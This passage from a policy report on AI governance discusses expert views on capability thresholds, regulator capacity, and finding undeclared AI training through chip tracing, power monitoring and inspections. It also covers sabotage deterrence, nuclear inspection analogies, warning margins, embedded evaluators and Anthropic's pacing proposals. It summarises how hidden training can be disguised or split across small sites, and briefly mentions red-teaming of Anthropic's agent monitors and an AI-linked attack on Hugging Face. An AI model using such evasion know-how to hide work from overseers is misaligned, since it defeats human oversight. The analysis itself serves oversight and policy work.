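Researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts about this in autumn 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 166 of the 379 people invited. Each rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
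|---|---|
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The least popular option is close to how capability thresholds work under SB 53 and the EU code. The experts were probably most worried about self-interest. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). The NSA's classified benchmark would be hard for outsiders to verify, even though no company controls it.

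The experts preferred accredited independent organisations (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. They wanted tests before release (1.46) and at regular intervals (1.41). Support was weaker for tests during training (0.83) and weakest for tests before training (0.46), although early tests would give regulators the most time.

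The experts also agreed that a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (1.16). Support was much lower among those in the private sector (0.5) than among everyone else (1.33). Such a requirement would address the most obvious gap in current law, but the lower private-sector support suggests that companies might resist it.

The survey is a limited guide to expert opinion. Most invitations went to members of an OECD network that advises on AI policy, and only 116 people finished the questionnaire. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questions may have led people to favour them. The answers also predate all the 2026 cases. But the wording alone is unlikely to explain a difference of two and a half points between panels and companies on a scale that spans only four points.

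### Staff and workload

A regulator with strong powers still needs people who can test models or judge other people's tests. California had very few in 2026. Friedrich (2026), in *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*, announced the state's first two AI science advisers, who started work in June. Michael Chen, formerly of METR, joined the Office of Emergency Services. Justin Norman joined the Department of Technology, which must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers.

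Chen's remit includes incidents, sabotage by AI agents and automated AI research, which are the right subjects. But he and Norman advise officials and do not run a testing laboratory, so California depends on developers and outside organisations for evidence of what models can do.

Britain is better staffed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing leading technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. They also warn it against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. The British government's £11 million fund for new technology to check AI systems is meant to support the wider industry, not AISI's own tests. For the EU, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide.

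Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 44 new models a year above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2027 and 2028. If testing each model took one team one to two weeks, as METR's time-horizon measurements do, the work would take 44 to 88 team-weeks a year. That would occupy roughly one or two teams full-time to measure only one kind of ability.

Regulators can limit such thorough testing to models near the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new ones a year. Measuring them would take one team 15 to 30 weeks, which is manageable even with extra tests for biology and hacking.

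Annual totals also don't show the busiest periods. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three new models between them. A single team that spent one to two weeks testing each model would have finished the third three to six weeks later. A regulator with three teams could have had all the results within two weeks, but two of those teams might have had little to do in a quieter month.

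## Finding developers who do not report: hardware, intelligence and weapons inspection

Regulators can test only the models they know about. A company that ignores the law or a government with a secret programme won't report its project, so officials have to find it some other way. Most methods involve looking for hardware, because training requires chips that somebody has to buy, house, power and cool.

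### What outsiders can see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its permission, and others depend on rules about the chips.

Regulators could start with sales records, since only a few companies make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for large sites. Even after more tracing, about a million chips might have no known owner.

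Data centres are easiest to recognise by their cooling equipment. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI combines satellite and aerial images of this equipment with land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. The method works well for large sites. A site with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers usually use as a unit of computing capacity, draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which stand out on a fairly small building. At 1,000 chips the equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one.

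Nobody had tried to hide those sites. *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although it suggests that one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Its estimate for unconcealed sites relies on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity use can also help reveal undeclared developers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW, which would be hard to miss on a public grid. However, a government might avoid the grid by generating its own power. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much.

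Spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews can reveal things that satellites cannot. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start using these methods within a year. Barnett suggests interviewing AI researchers regularly about their work, but this would fail if they moved to a country that refused to cooperate. Interviews would also reveal less once AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would need fewer recruits.

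Espionage may work better against some countries than others. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes an investigation that found security at leading AI companies "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". China may therefore find it fairly easy to learn what American companies are doing. The public knows much less about China's projects. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls even the country's total computing capacity an unanswered question.

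### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that one layer can catch what another misses. It covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip has run | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that states may not trust |
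| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors near chips | Power use and similar measurements | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Depends on how well people can lie |
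| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted messages | Hard for other countries to check |

The sensors can work quickly at a site inspectors already know about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied a data centre whose operator claims only to run existing models but secretly trains a new one. A power meter outside the chips detected most hidden training runs within a day, even when the operator tried to disguise them. The best disguise still hid the training after a day about one time in seven, but it required 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

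Meters can't detect training in buildings that don't have them. For hidden sites, much depends on the three layers that rely on people, which Baker and colleagues think could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that cheaters could evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) is more optimistic. It concludes that, with a serious effort, countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. That would still be too slow for a regulator who needed to find a secret project this year.

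### How soon inspectors would find a hidden project

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates how many inspections it would take to find a project that has split its training between many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally.

The smallest sites in the analysis have 16 H100s, the most that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. Each site would use about 26 kilowatts (kW) day and night, including cooling, or about the same as 20 American households. A site with its own electricity meter would be easy to spot because most businesses use far less power at night. In one sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only 0.8% had such steady demand.

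Electricity companies have found similar loads before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at up to 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kW. The utility helped cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power that entered each part of the grid with the power that customers' meters recorded.

A careful developer would hide the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that use at least five times as much power as a 16-chip site, and supposes that inspectors visit a random share f of them. If the project uses n of these sites, the chance that inspectors miss it entirely is (1 − f)ⁿ.

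| Computing used in training (operations) | Hidden 16-chip sites needed to finish in two years | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,100 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,650 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 |

The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so these numbers are large but not absurd. Smaller projects are harder to find because they need fewer sites.

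Rivals may be only months apart, so the chance of detection over periods shorter than two years matters too. With 2,650 inspections a year, the formula gives a 39% chance of finding the 10²⁶ project within four months, rising to 50% between five and six months. Detection could therefore take longer than the four-month lead that some closed models have over open-weight ones.

The developer could finish sooner by using more chips at more sites, but this would make the project easier to find. With ten times as many sites, training would take about a tenth of the time, but each random visit would be about ten times as likely to reach one of them, so the chance of discovery before training ended would stay roughly the same.

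For these estimates, Parshall makes the favourable assumptions that inspectors always recognise the chips when they visit the right building and that they can trust the grid data. Allowing for small sites inside much larger businesses raises the number of inspections for the 10²⁶ project to about 6,750 a year. The method suits a government looking for a private project in its own country. A state running a secret project could falsify the electricity records and turn foreign inspectors away.

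*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips if they had an agreement in place. It also estimates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. If that is right, inspectors would have years to find the project.

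However, 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count is about 300,000. At the speed Parshall assumes for an H100, that many chips in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about seven weeks. The decade is reassuring only if building a dangerous model would require far more computing than that, or research that a small secret team could not do quickly.

### From hardware to capability

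Unlike testing a model, hardware evidence may alert officials to a project before the dangerous capability exists, because developers have to buy chips and find somewhere to put them before training starts. The detection lag, as defined earlier, could then be negative.

Finding a developer's chips shows only that it could carry out a large training run. The same data centre could train a model that makes films or one that helps design pathogens, and two developers with equal hardware can get very different results if one has better methods or data. Even a meter that distinguishes training from ordinary use doesn't show what the model is learning.

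Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might prove a model stayed under a compute limit without showing that the limit addresses the danger. Even if a compute threshold were perfectly enforced, governments would still need to test what models can do.

The last step towards a dangerous capability may also take little computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1% of the computing of the original training. A developer could train a general model openly and then add a dangerous ability on a much smaller set of chips. Distillation can also give a model abilities that regulators would not expect from the size of its training run.

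An official who finds an undeclared data centre still needs to get access to the model inside and test it. This could take weeks or months, and the developer could use the time to move the weights.

### How the hardware signal weakens

Hardware evidence gets weaker as training methods improve. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, the computing that a capability requires falls threefold a year. If it takes 10²⁶ operations today, then after t years it takes

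10²⁶ / 3ᵗ operations.

After two years, that is 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The capability is just as dangerous as before, but in Parshall's estimates the number of hidden sites falls from 131 to about 15, and inspectors need more than 20,000 visits a year instead of 2,650 for the same chance of success.

At the fastest rate, 60-fold a year, the requirement would fall to 2.8 × 10²² operations after two years. One 16-chip site could perform that many in less than four weeks if the model fitted in its memory. Random inspections would then have almost no chance of finding the site in time.

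Restrictions on AI research could slow the improvement in training methods. In a scenario Parshall uses, a treaty holds that improvement to 1.5-fold a year, so a tenfold reduction in the computing power needed for training would take almost six years instead of about two. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce, though, particularly against people who need only a few chips to test an idea.

Chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per unit of electricity grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could after two years provide the computing power of roughly 26,000 H100s instead of 10,000. Together with the threefold yearly improvement in methods, this would cut the electricity needed to develop the same capability by a factor of about 23 over those two years.

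Smuggling makes the sales records less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's computing capacity. Indictments and news investigations accounted for only about 300,000, and Epoch AI's median guess is that investigators detect a quarter of the chips that leave legal channels.

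Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The allegations against Megaspeed remain unproven, and the missing chips may not all have gone to China. But roughly 50,000 chips are missing, more than twice as many as Parshall calculates a developer would need to complete a 10²⁷ run within two years.

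Distributed training lets a developer use chips in many places, but memory limits can make this much harder because each site has to hold a full copy of the model. Under the treaty's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, a 10²⁷ run would need about 34,000 small sites instead of 1,313. For a 10²⁵ run, the limit would raise the number only from 13 to 15. Memory limits therefore help most while training a dangerous model still takes a lot of compute.

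Once someone releases or steals the weights of a dangerous model, it can run on a few chips, and regulators have no large training run left to detect. Barnett proposes that governments then monitor even small groups of chips, but expects this to be very difficult. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in hacking, so hardware monitoring may protect people from a particular capability for only a short time.

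### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think rival states could stop dangerous projects without a common regulator. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work.

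They start from the threat that a race for superintelligence poses to every other state. If a government controls the resulting AI, it may dominate its rivals, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals have reason to sabotage the project either way. They might begin with cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack the data centres if that failed. A government that expects this should hesitate to start.

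Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

The proposal has advantages over ordinary regulation. A state can act without the developer's cooperation or a new law, so it could respond quickly. It also doesn't need an exact measure of capability if it is willing to act on suspicion. The largest projects are the easiest to find and probably also the most likely to reach a dangerous capability first.

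Before a state attacks a rival's data centres, it has to decide which ones to attack and when. Satellite images can't distinguish a dangerous training run from an ordinary one. A state that waits for proof may act too late, but acting on weak evidence may start a conflict over a harmless project. Hendrycks and colleagues list surveilling rivals and defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems of deterrence, meaning those with no clear-cut solution. More openness is part of their answer.

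Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to verify it can threaten a country's security. A detailed view of a data centre might reassure a rival that no dangerous training is taking place, but would also help it plan an attack.

The time available may shrink as well. In Gan's illustrative model, an agreed pause stops being worthwhile once a country has less than about seven months to respond to a secret advance. Because computing power keeps growing, the pause reaches that point in month 19. The response in Gan's model is to restart one's own programme. Sabotage might take less time, but it would still fail against a project that nobody found until it had finished.

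Deterrence also depends on what the cheating state stands to gain. Parshall gives a standard condition from the theory of inspections, under which a calculating state cheats if

P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty).

If the gain is nine times the penalty, the state cheats unless it expects at least a 90% chance of being caught. A government that hopes for lasting dominance might consider a wrecked data centre a small loss. The threat of war would increase the penalty, but the state might not believe it.

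Close competition makes sabotage less effective. If an attacker destroyed one company's data centre, other companies in the same country might be only a few weeks or months behind, with their own chips and perhaps some of the same staff. The attacker would have to hit several targets, and the first attack would warn the rest. Copies of the weights kept elsewhere would also survive. Sabotage might delay a large, visible project, but it is much less promising against several close rivals or one small hidden site.

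### What nuclear inspectors mean by timely

Nuclear inspectors have faced the problem of timing for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims for "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful use. It defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

The agency bases its time goals on how long it would take a state to turn different materials into parts for a weapon.

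| Material | Basic time goal for detection |
|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | One year |

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites a target of about 90% for the probability of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. Inspectors could meet this target and still detect a diversion too late. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, so if inspectors took a month to detect a diversion, the state could already have made the parts.

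AI regulators could set their goals in a similar way, by testing at intervals shorter than the time a developer needs to cross the warning margin, but they would have to keep shortening the intervals. Physics fixes the amount of plutonium needed for a given bomb design, and better designs have reduced it only slowly. If the amount fell by two-thirds each year, 8 kilograms would become less than 1 kilogram after two years.

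### Programmes found late and early

Inspectors can do their job and still miss a weapons programme, as they did in Iraq in the 1980s. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq was also secretly working to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors learned how large the programme was only after the Gulf War in 1991, by which time it had been running for most of a decade.

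AI regulators face a similar danger. An institute could test every model a company submits and know nothing about another model on the company's computers. After Iraq, the IAEA created a stronger agreement that gave inspectors more information and wider access, but its board didn't approve the standard text until 1997, and countries could decline to sign it.

Sabotage may also make a programme harder to detect. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it started operating. This removed one possible source of plutonium, but Iraq then expanded its secret work on uranium enrichment. A state that loses a large AI data centre might likewise move to smaller sites that are harder to find.

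The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme for even longer. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then developed weapons in a network of supposedly civilian institutes. An anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, but the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove what had happened. They learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

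The convention had no inspectorate, so inspection did not fail here as it did in Iraq. The case does show that tens of thousands of people can work on a programme for many years without outsiders learning its full extent. Baker and colleagues are right to value whistleblowers, but a regulator can't count on one coming forward within months.

Intelligence agencies did much better with Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow, which they found while Iran was still building it. The American, British and French leaders announced its existence in September 2009, days after Iran had told the IAEA about it. Iran did not start enriching uranium there until more than two years later, so the authorities had time to respond. Finding an AI data centre early could do the same, provided the developer could not move the chips to another site.

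Nuclear tests have been easier to detect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the international monitoring system detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Evidence is mixed on whether a state secretly tested a weapon in the 1979 Vela incident. But an explosion reveals a bomb only after someone has built it, and training a dangerous AI model need not produce any comparable signal.

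### How far the comparison goes

AI chips, like nuclear material, come from a small number of specialised facilities, so governments can monitor production much more easily than they can search every building. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that hidden facilities would get no new chips if this monitoring worked. Investigators would then have to find only the chips that had disappeared before monitoring began.

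The comparison with nuclear weapons no longer holds once training is finished. Inspectors can measure plutonium and check the amount against the records, but they have no similar way to account for every copy of a model's weights.

In other respects AI is more like biology. The same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, just as the same chips can train harmless or dangerous models, so inspectors who find the equipment learn little about its purpose. A pathogen can also multiply from a small sample. The Soviet case therefore shows the limits of looking for hardware better than Iraq does.

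The historical record leaves out any programme that stayed secret, but Baker gives some reasons to think that few nuclear programmes did. A new government may reveal what an old one concealed, and a state that wants nuclear weapons to deter its enemies usually has to let them know it has some. But a state that hoped to surprise its rivals with a powerful AI system would have good reason to keep it secret until it was ready.

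## Proposals for earlier warning

Inspectors may find a hidden project too late or not at all, so most proposals for earlier warning start with the developers that governments already know about. Some would trigger a warning at a lower level of capability, get information from companies faster, or slow development while officials respond. Barnett wants governments to prepare restrictions without waiting for a warning.

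### Warning margins

Google DeepMind's safety framework uses early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold low enough to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. A model that reaches an alert threshold isn't yet dangerous, but the company should start preparing for one that is. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every company policy in its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds, in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and automated AI research.

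How low the alarm must be depends on how slowly people react and how fast models improve. The following figures are this report's own illustration. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and takes one month to report a result, and the regulator takes two months to act. If a model passes the alarm level just after a test, six months go by before the restriction takes effect. For an ability that doubles every d months,

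alarm level = danger level / 2^((L + R)/d),

where L + R, the detection lag plus the response time, is six months here. The table gives the highest safe alarm level as a percentage of the danger level. Testing every month instead of every three cuts L + R to four months.

| Doubling time | Tests every three months | Tests every month |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 59% | 71% |
| 4.7 months | 41% | 55% |
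| 3.6 months | 31% | 46% |

AISI estimated in February that AI time horizons for hacking double every 4.7 months. At that rate, they grow about 2.4 times in six months. If danger began at a time horizon of 40 hours, an alarm would have to go off at about 16.5 hours to give six months' warning.

A margin can also become too small after a regulator has set it. In November 2025, AISI still estimated the doubling time at eight months, and a regulator using that estimate would have set the alarm at 59%. At the 4.7-month pace, a developer crosses that margin in three and a half months, and the restriction comes two and a half months late.

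These percentages assume that someone knows the danger level. If the regulator's guess is twice the true level, the alarm will go off one doubling late, which uses up 4.7 of the six months. A regulator could allow for this by setting the alarm lower still, but the alarm would then flag many models that are far from dangerous. Companies would probably tolerate these false alarms better if they led only to closer testing and the drafting of orders, and restrictions followed only if the tests confirmed the danger.

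A sudden jump in capability can exceed a safety margin of any fixed size. If the alarm is set at 41% of the danger level, a model just below the alarm could be followed by one 2.4 times as capable, at the danger level. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 2.4 times its estimate for a model released two and a half months earlier. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, but if it is right, a single release was enough to cross a margin of that size. Testing more often would not have helped unless there was an intermediate version to test, perhaps partway through the training run.

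Better elicitation can have the same effect without a new model. When AISI raised its token limit, the newest models' measured time horizon grew about sevenfold. A regulator who relied on the lower limit could therefore believe a model was well below the alarm when it had already passed the danger level.

Jumps in capability may become more likely as companies automate their research. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, warns that automation could make progress outpace people's ability to measure capabilities and test safeguards. It also gives reasons why progress could slow down.

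Regulators have weak grounds for relying on the safety margins in companies' written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends such margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the best got 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, so close rivals could loosen their standards together. The scores assess companies' written commitments, and some companies may do better in practice.

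Warning margins protect people only from models that somebody tests. If one developer stays outside the system, a warning from tests of the leading developer's model still gives officials a rough idea of when the untested developer will reach the same level. If that developer usually trails the leader by four months, officials would have about four months to prepare defences, but no way to stop the developer.

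### Evaluators inside companies

A warning is of little use to a regulator who learns of it only when the company releases the model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before it was announced in April. AISI published its results six days after the announcement, so the model had been in use for almost seven weeks before the public saw an independent assessment.

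*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting independent evaluators inside AI companies. They would usually work in the company's offices and have access similar to an employee's, including to internal models, staff, documents and records of what AI agents have done. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

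There have been two small trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to watch its internal agents, and found several weaknesses nobody had known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

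These trials show that outsiders can find flaws in a company's monitoring within weeks. Neither trial tested whether embedded evaluators would notice a dangerous capability sooner than anyone else.

The proposal contains fairly little about capabilities. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to start by examining how the company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models have the aims it intended. These checks don't measure whether a model could help make a pathogen. But someone with an employee's access would probably notice if researchers were handing most of their work to a model, which is the precursor that outsiders find hardest to see.

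The route from an evaluator to a regulator is also long. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious concerns go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body. As the system matures, they see a role for government when other mechanisms have failed to deal with a particularly serious concern. They also want detailed public reports at least every three months. A regulator relying on quarterly reports would wait an average of about six and a half weeks to learn of a finding made at a random time, even if evaluators wrote each report instantly.

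A duty to tell the regulator at once would remove most of that delay. If continuous assessment also removed the three-month interval between tests in the earlier example, L + R would fall from six months to three, and the alarm could be set at 64% of the danger level instead of 41%. However, staff might speak less freely to evaluators who report to the government.

Companies worry most about trade secrets and about what evaluators might uncover. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before joining a competitor. The company could remove sensitive information from a report, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the cuts affected the conclusions. Without these protections, evaluators would depend heavily on the company's goodwill. In October, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR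 had found most informative about how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

An organisation with evaluators at two rival companies could directly measure how far the follower is behind the leader, instead of estimating the gap from their release dates. However, companies agree to admit evaluators because of confidentiality rules, and those rules might prevent the organisation from sharing the result.

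The leading American companies seem willing to start hosting embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to doing so, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft have signalled general support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with evaluators. If another company refuses, evaluators at one company still give useful warning by showing what is now possible, but they can't tell a regulator how far the other company has got.

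### Reports, employees and technical standards

Companies could also tell the government about internal models directly. Barnett wants them to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and suggests on-site inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Existing laws require some reporting on internal use, but none sets a deadline for reporting a new dangerous capability. If lawmakers applied the 72-hour deadline that New York will set for incidents to these capabilities, the longest delay between discovery and report would fall from about thirteen weeks, under California's quarterly schedule, to three days.

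A reporting deadline takes effect only once a company notices the capability. It also gives companies a reason not to look very hard for such capabilities, unless the law requires testing.

Employees can report what a company would prefer to keep quiet. Insiders told Axios about Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models, but outsiders had no way to check what they said. With legal protection and a secure way to reach officials, such people could give a regulator details it could check.

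Unlike embedded evaluators, whistleblowers are useful even when their employer refuses to cooperate. Whistleblower protection works best within one country. An American law can't protect an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory, though a foreign government could offer asylum. Nobody can predict when someone will come forward, so whistleblowing is an unreliable way to get a warning within a few months.

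The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It sets out new practices and controls that the institute wants to develop with companies and that could later become formal technical standards.

Shared standards could save time at the recognition stage. If two companies ran the same tests and used the same words for the results, officials would not have to work out whether the companies were describing the same danger, as they would have had to with the Fudan and Shanghai tests. But AISI says it does not seek to impose requirements, so a company in a hurry could ignore the standards, and they would help only with companies that adopted them.

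### Amodei's plan to slow development

The proposals so far aim to help officials act faster. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), the first of two essays, argues that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up.

The November essay outlines legislation that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Officials could respond faster with this power because they would not have to wait for a new law.

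The most original part of the proposal is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait. The company could still sell the model or use it for other work, so the wait would limit automated AI research but would not by itself prevent the model from helping people develop weapons.

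In the earlier example, the company needs one month to report a result and the regulator needs two to act. If testing starts on the day training ends and gives an answer quickly, those three months fill a 90-day wait. A 60-day wait would end a month too soon. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In this example, it would end before the report reached the regulator.

The period set by the rule would begin once a model was judged significantly more capable than earlier ones. This is easier to judge than whether the model is dangerous, which a regulator would not have to prove. Companies could try to avoid the rule by improving their models in many small steps, none of them significant on its own.

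In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who favours a much longer slowdown, estimates how much time each measure would gain. The estimates are medians from a model of AI progress, and those for the 60- to 90-day wait are highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
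|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it applies to every small improvement, so a rule with loopholes would gain less.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did this mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its aims match what its makers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland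 could both be right, because six weeks is a large part of one company's lead over its rivals, but Anthropic continued its research in the meantime, which made the delay to dangerous capabilities much shorter.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that once AI can improve itself, it might need six more generations of Claude to reach extreme levels of capability, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

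Other critics distrust the motive. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic had earlier called for a slowdown days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Scientific American reported that sceptics thought such announcements might be a business strategy that drew regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic kept racing towards it.

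Tests, audits and resident evaluators cost a newcomer a larger share of its budget than they cost Anthropic, and a law that kept newcomers out would protect the leading companies. But the waiting period burdens the company with the strongest new model most, and that is often Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei's view that obeying the new rules should not protect companies from liability for harm, and that states should be free to pass stronger rules in most areas. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably have asked for protection from liability and a ban on stronger state rules.

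The plan is much weaker if a capable developer doesn't take part. Suppose a foreign company is four months behind the leading American one in automated research. If the wait delays only the American company, by two months, its lead falls to two months. The lead might shrink by less than that, because followers learn partly from the leader and would have less to copy if it slowed down.

Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz, who finds Anthropic's overall approach inadequate, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Lifland objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. A delay of a few months, only to let regulators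 test a model, could fit within that lead but would not provide the years that Lifland thinks safety research needs.

### An international alarm

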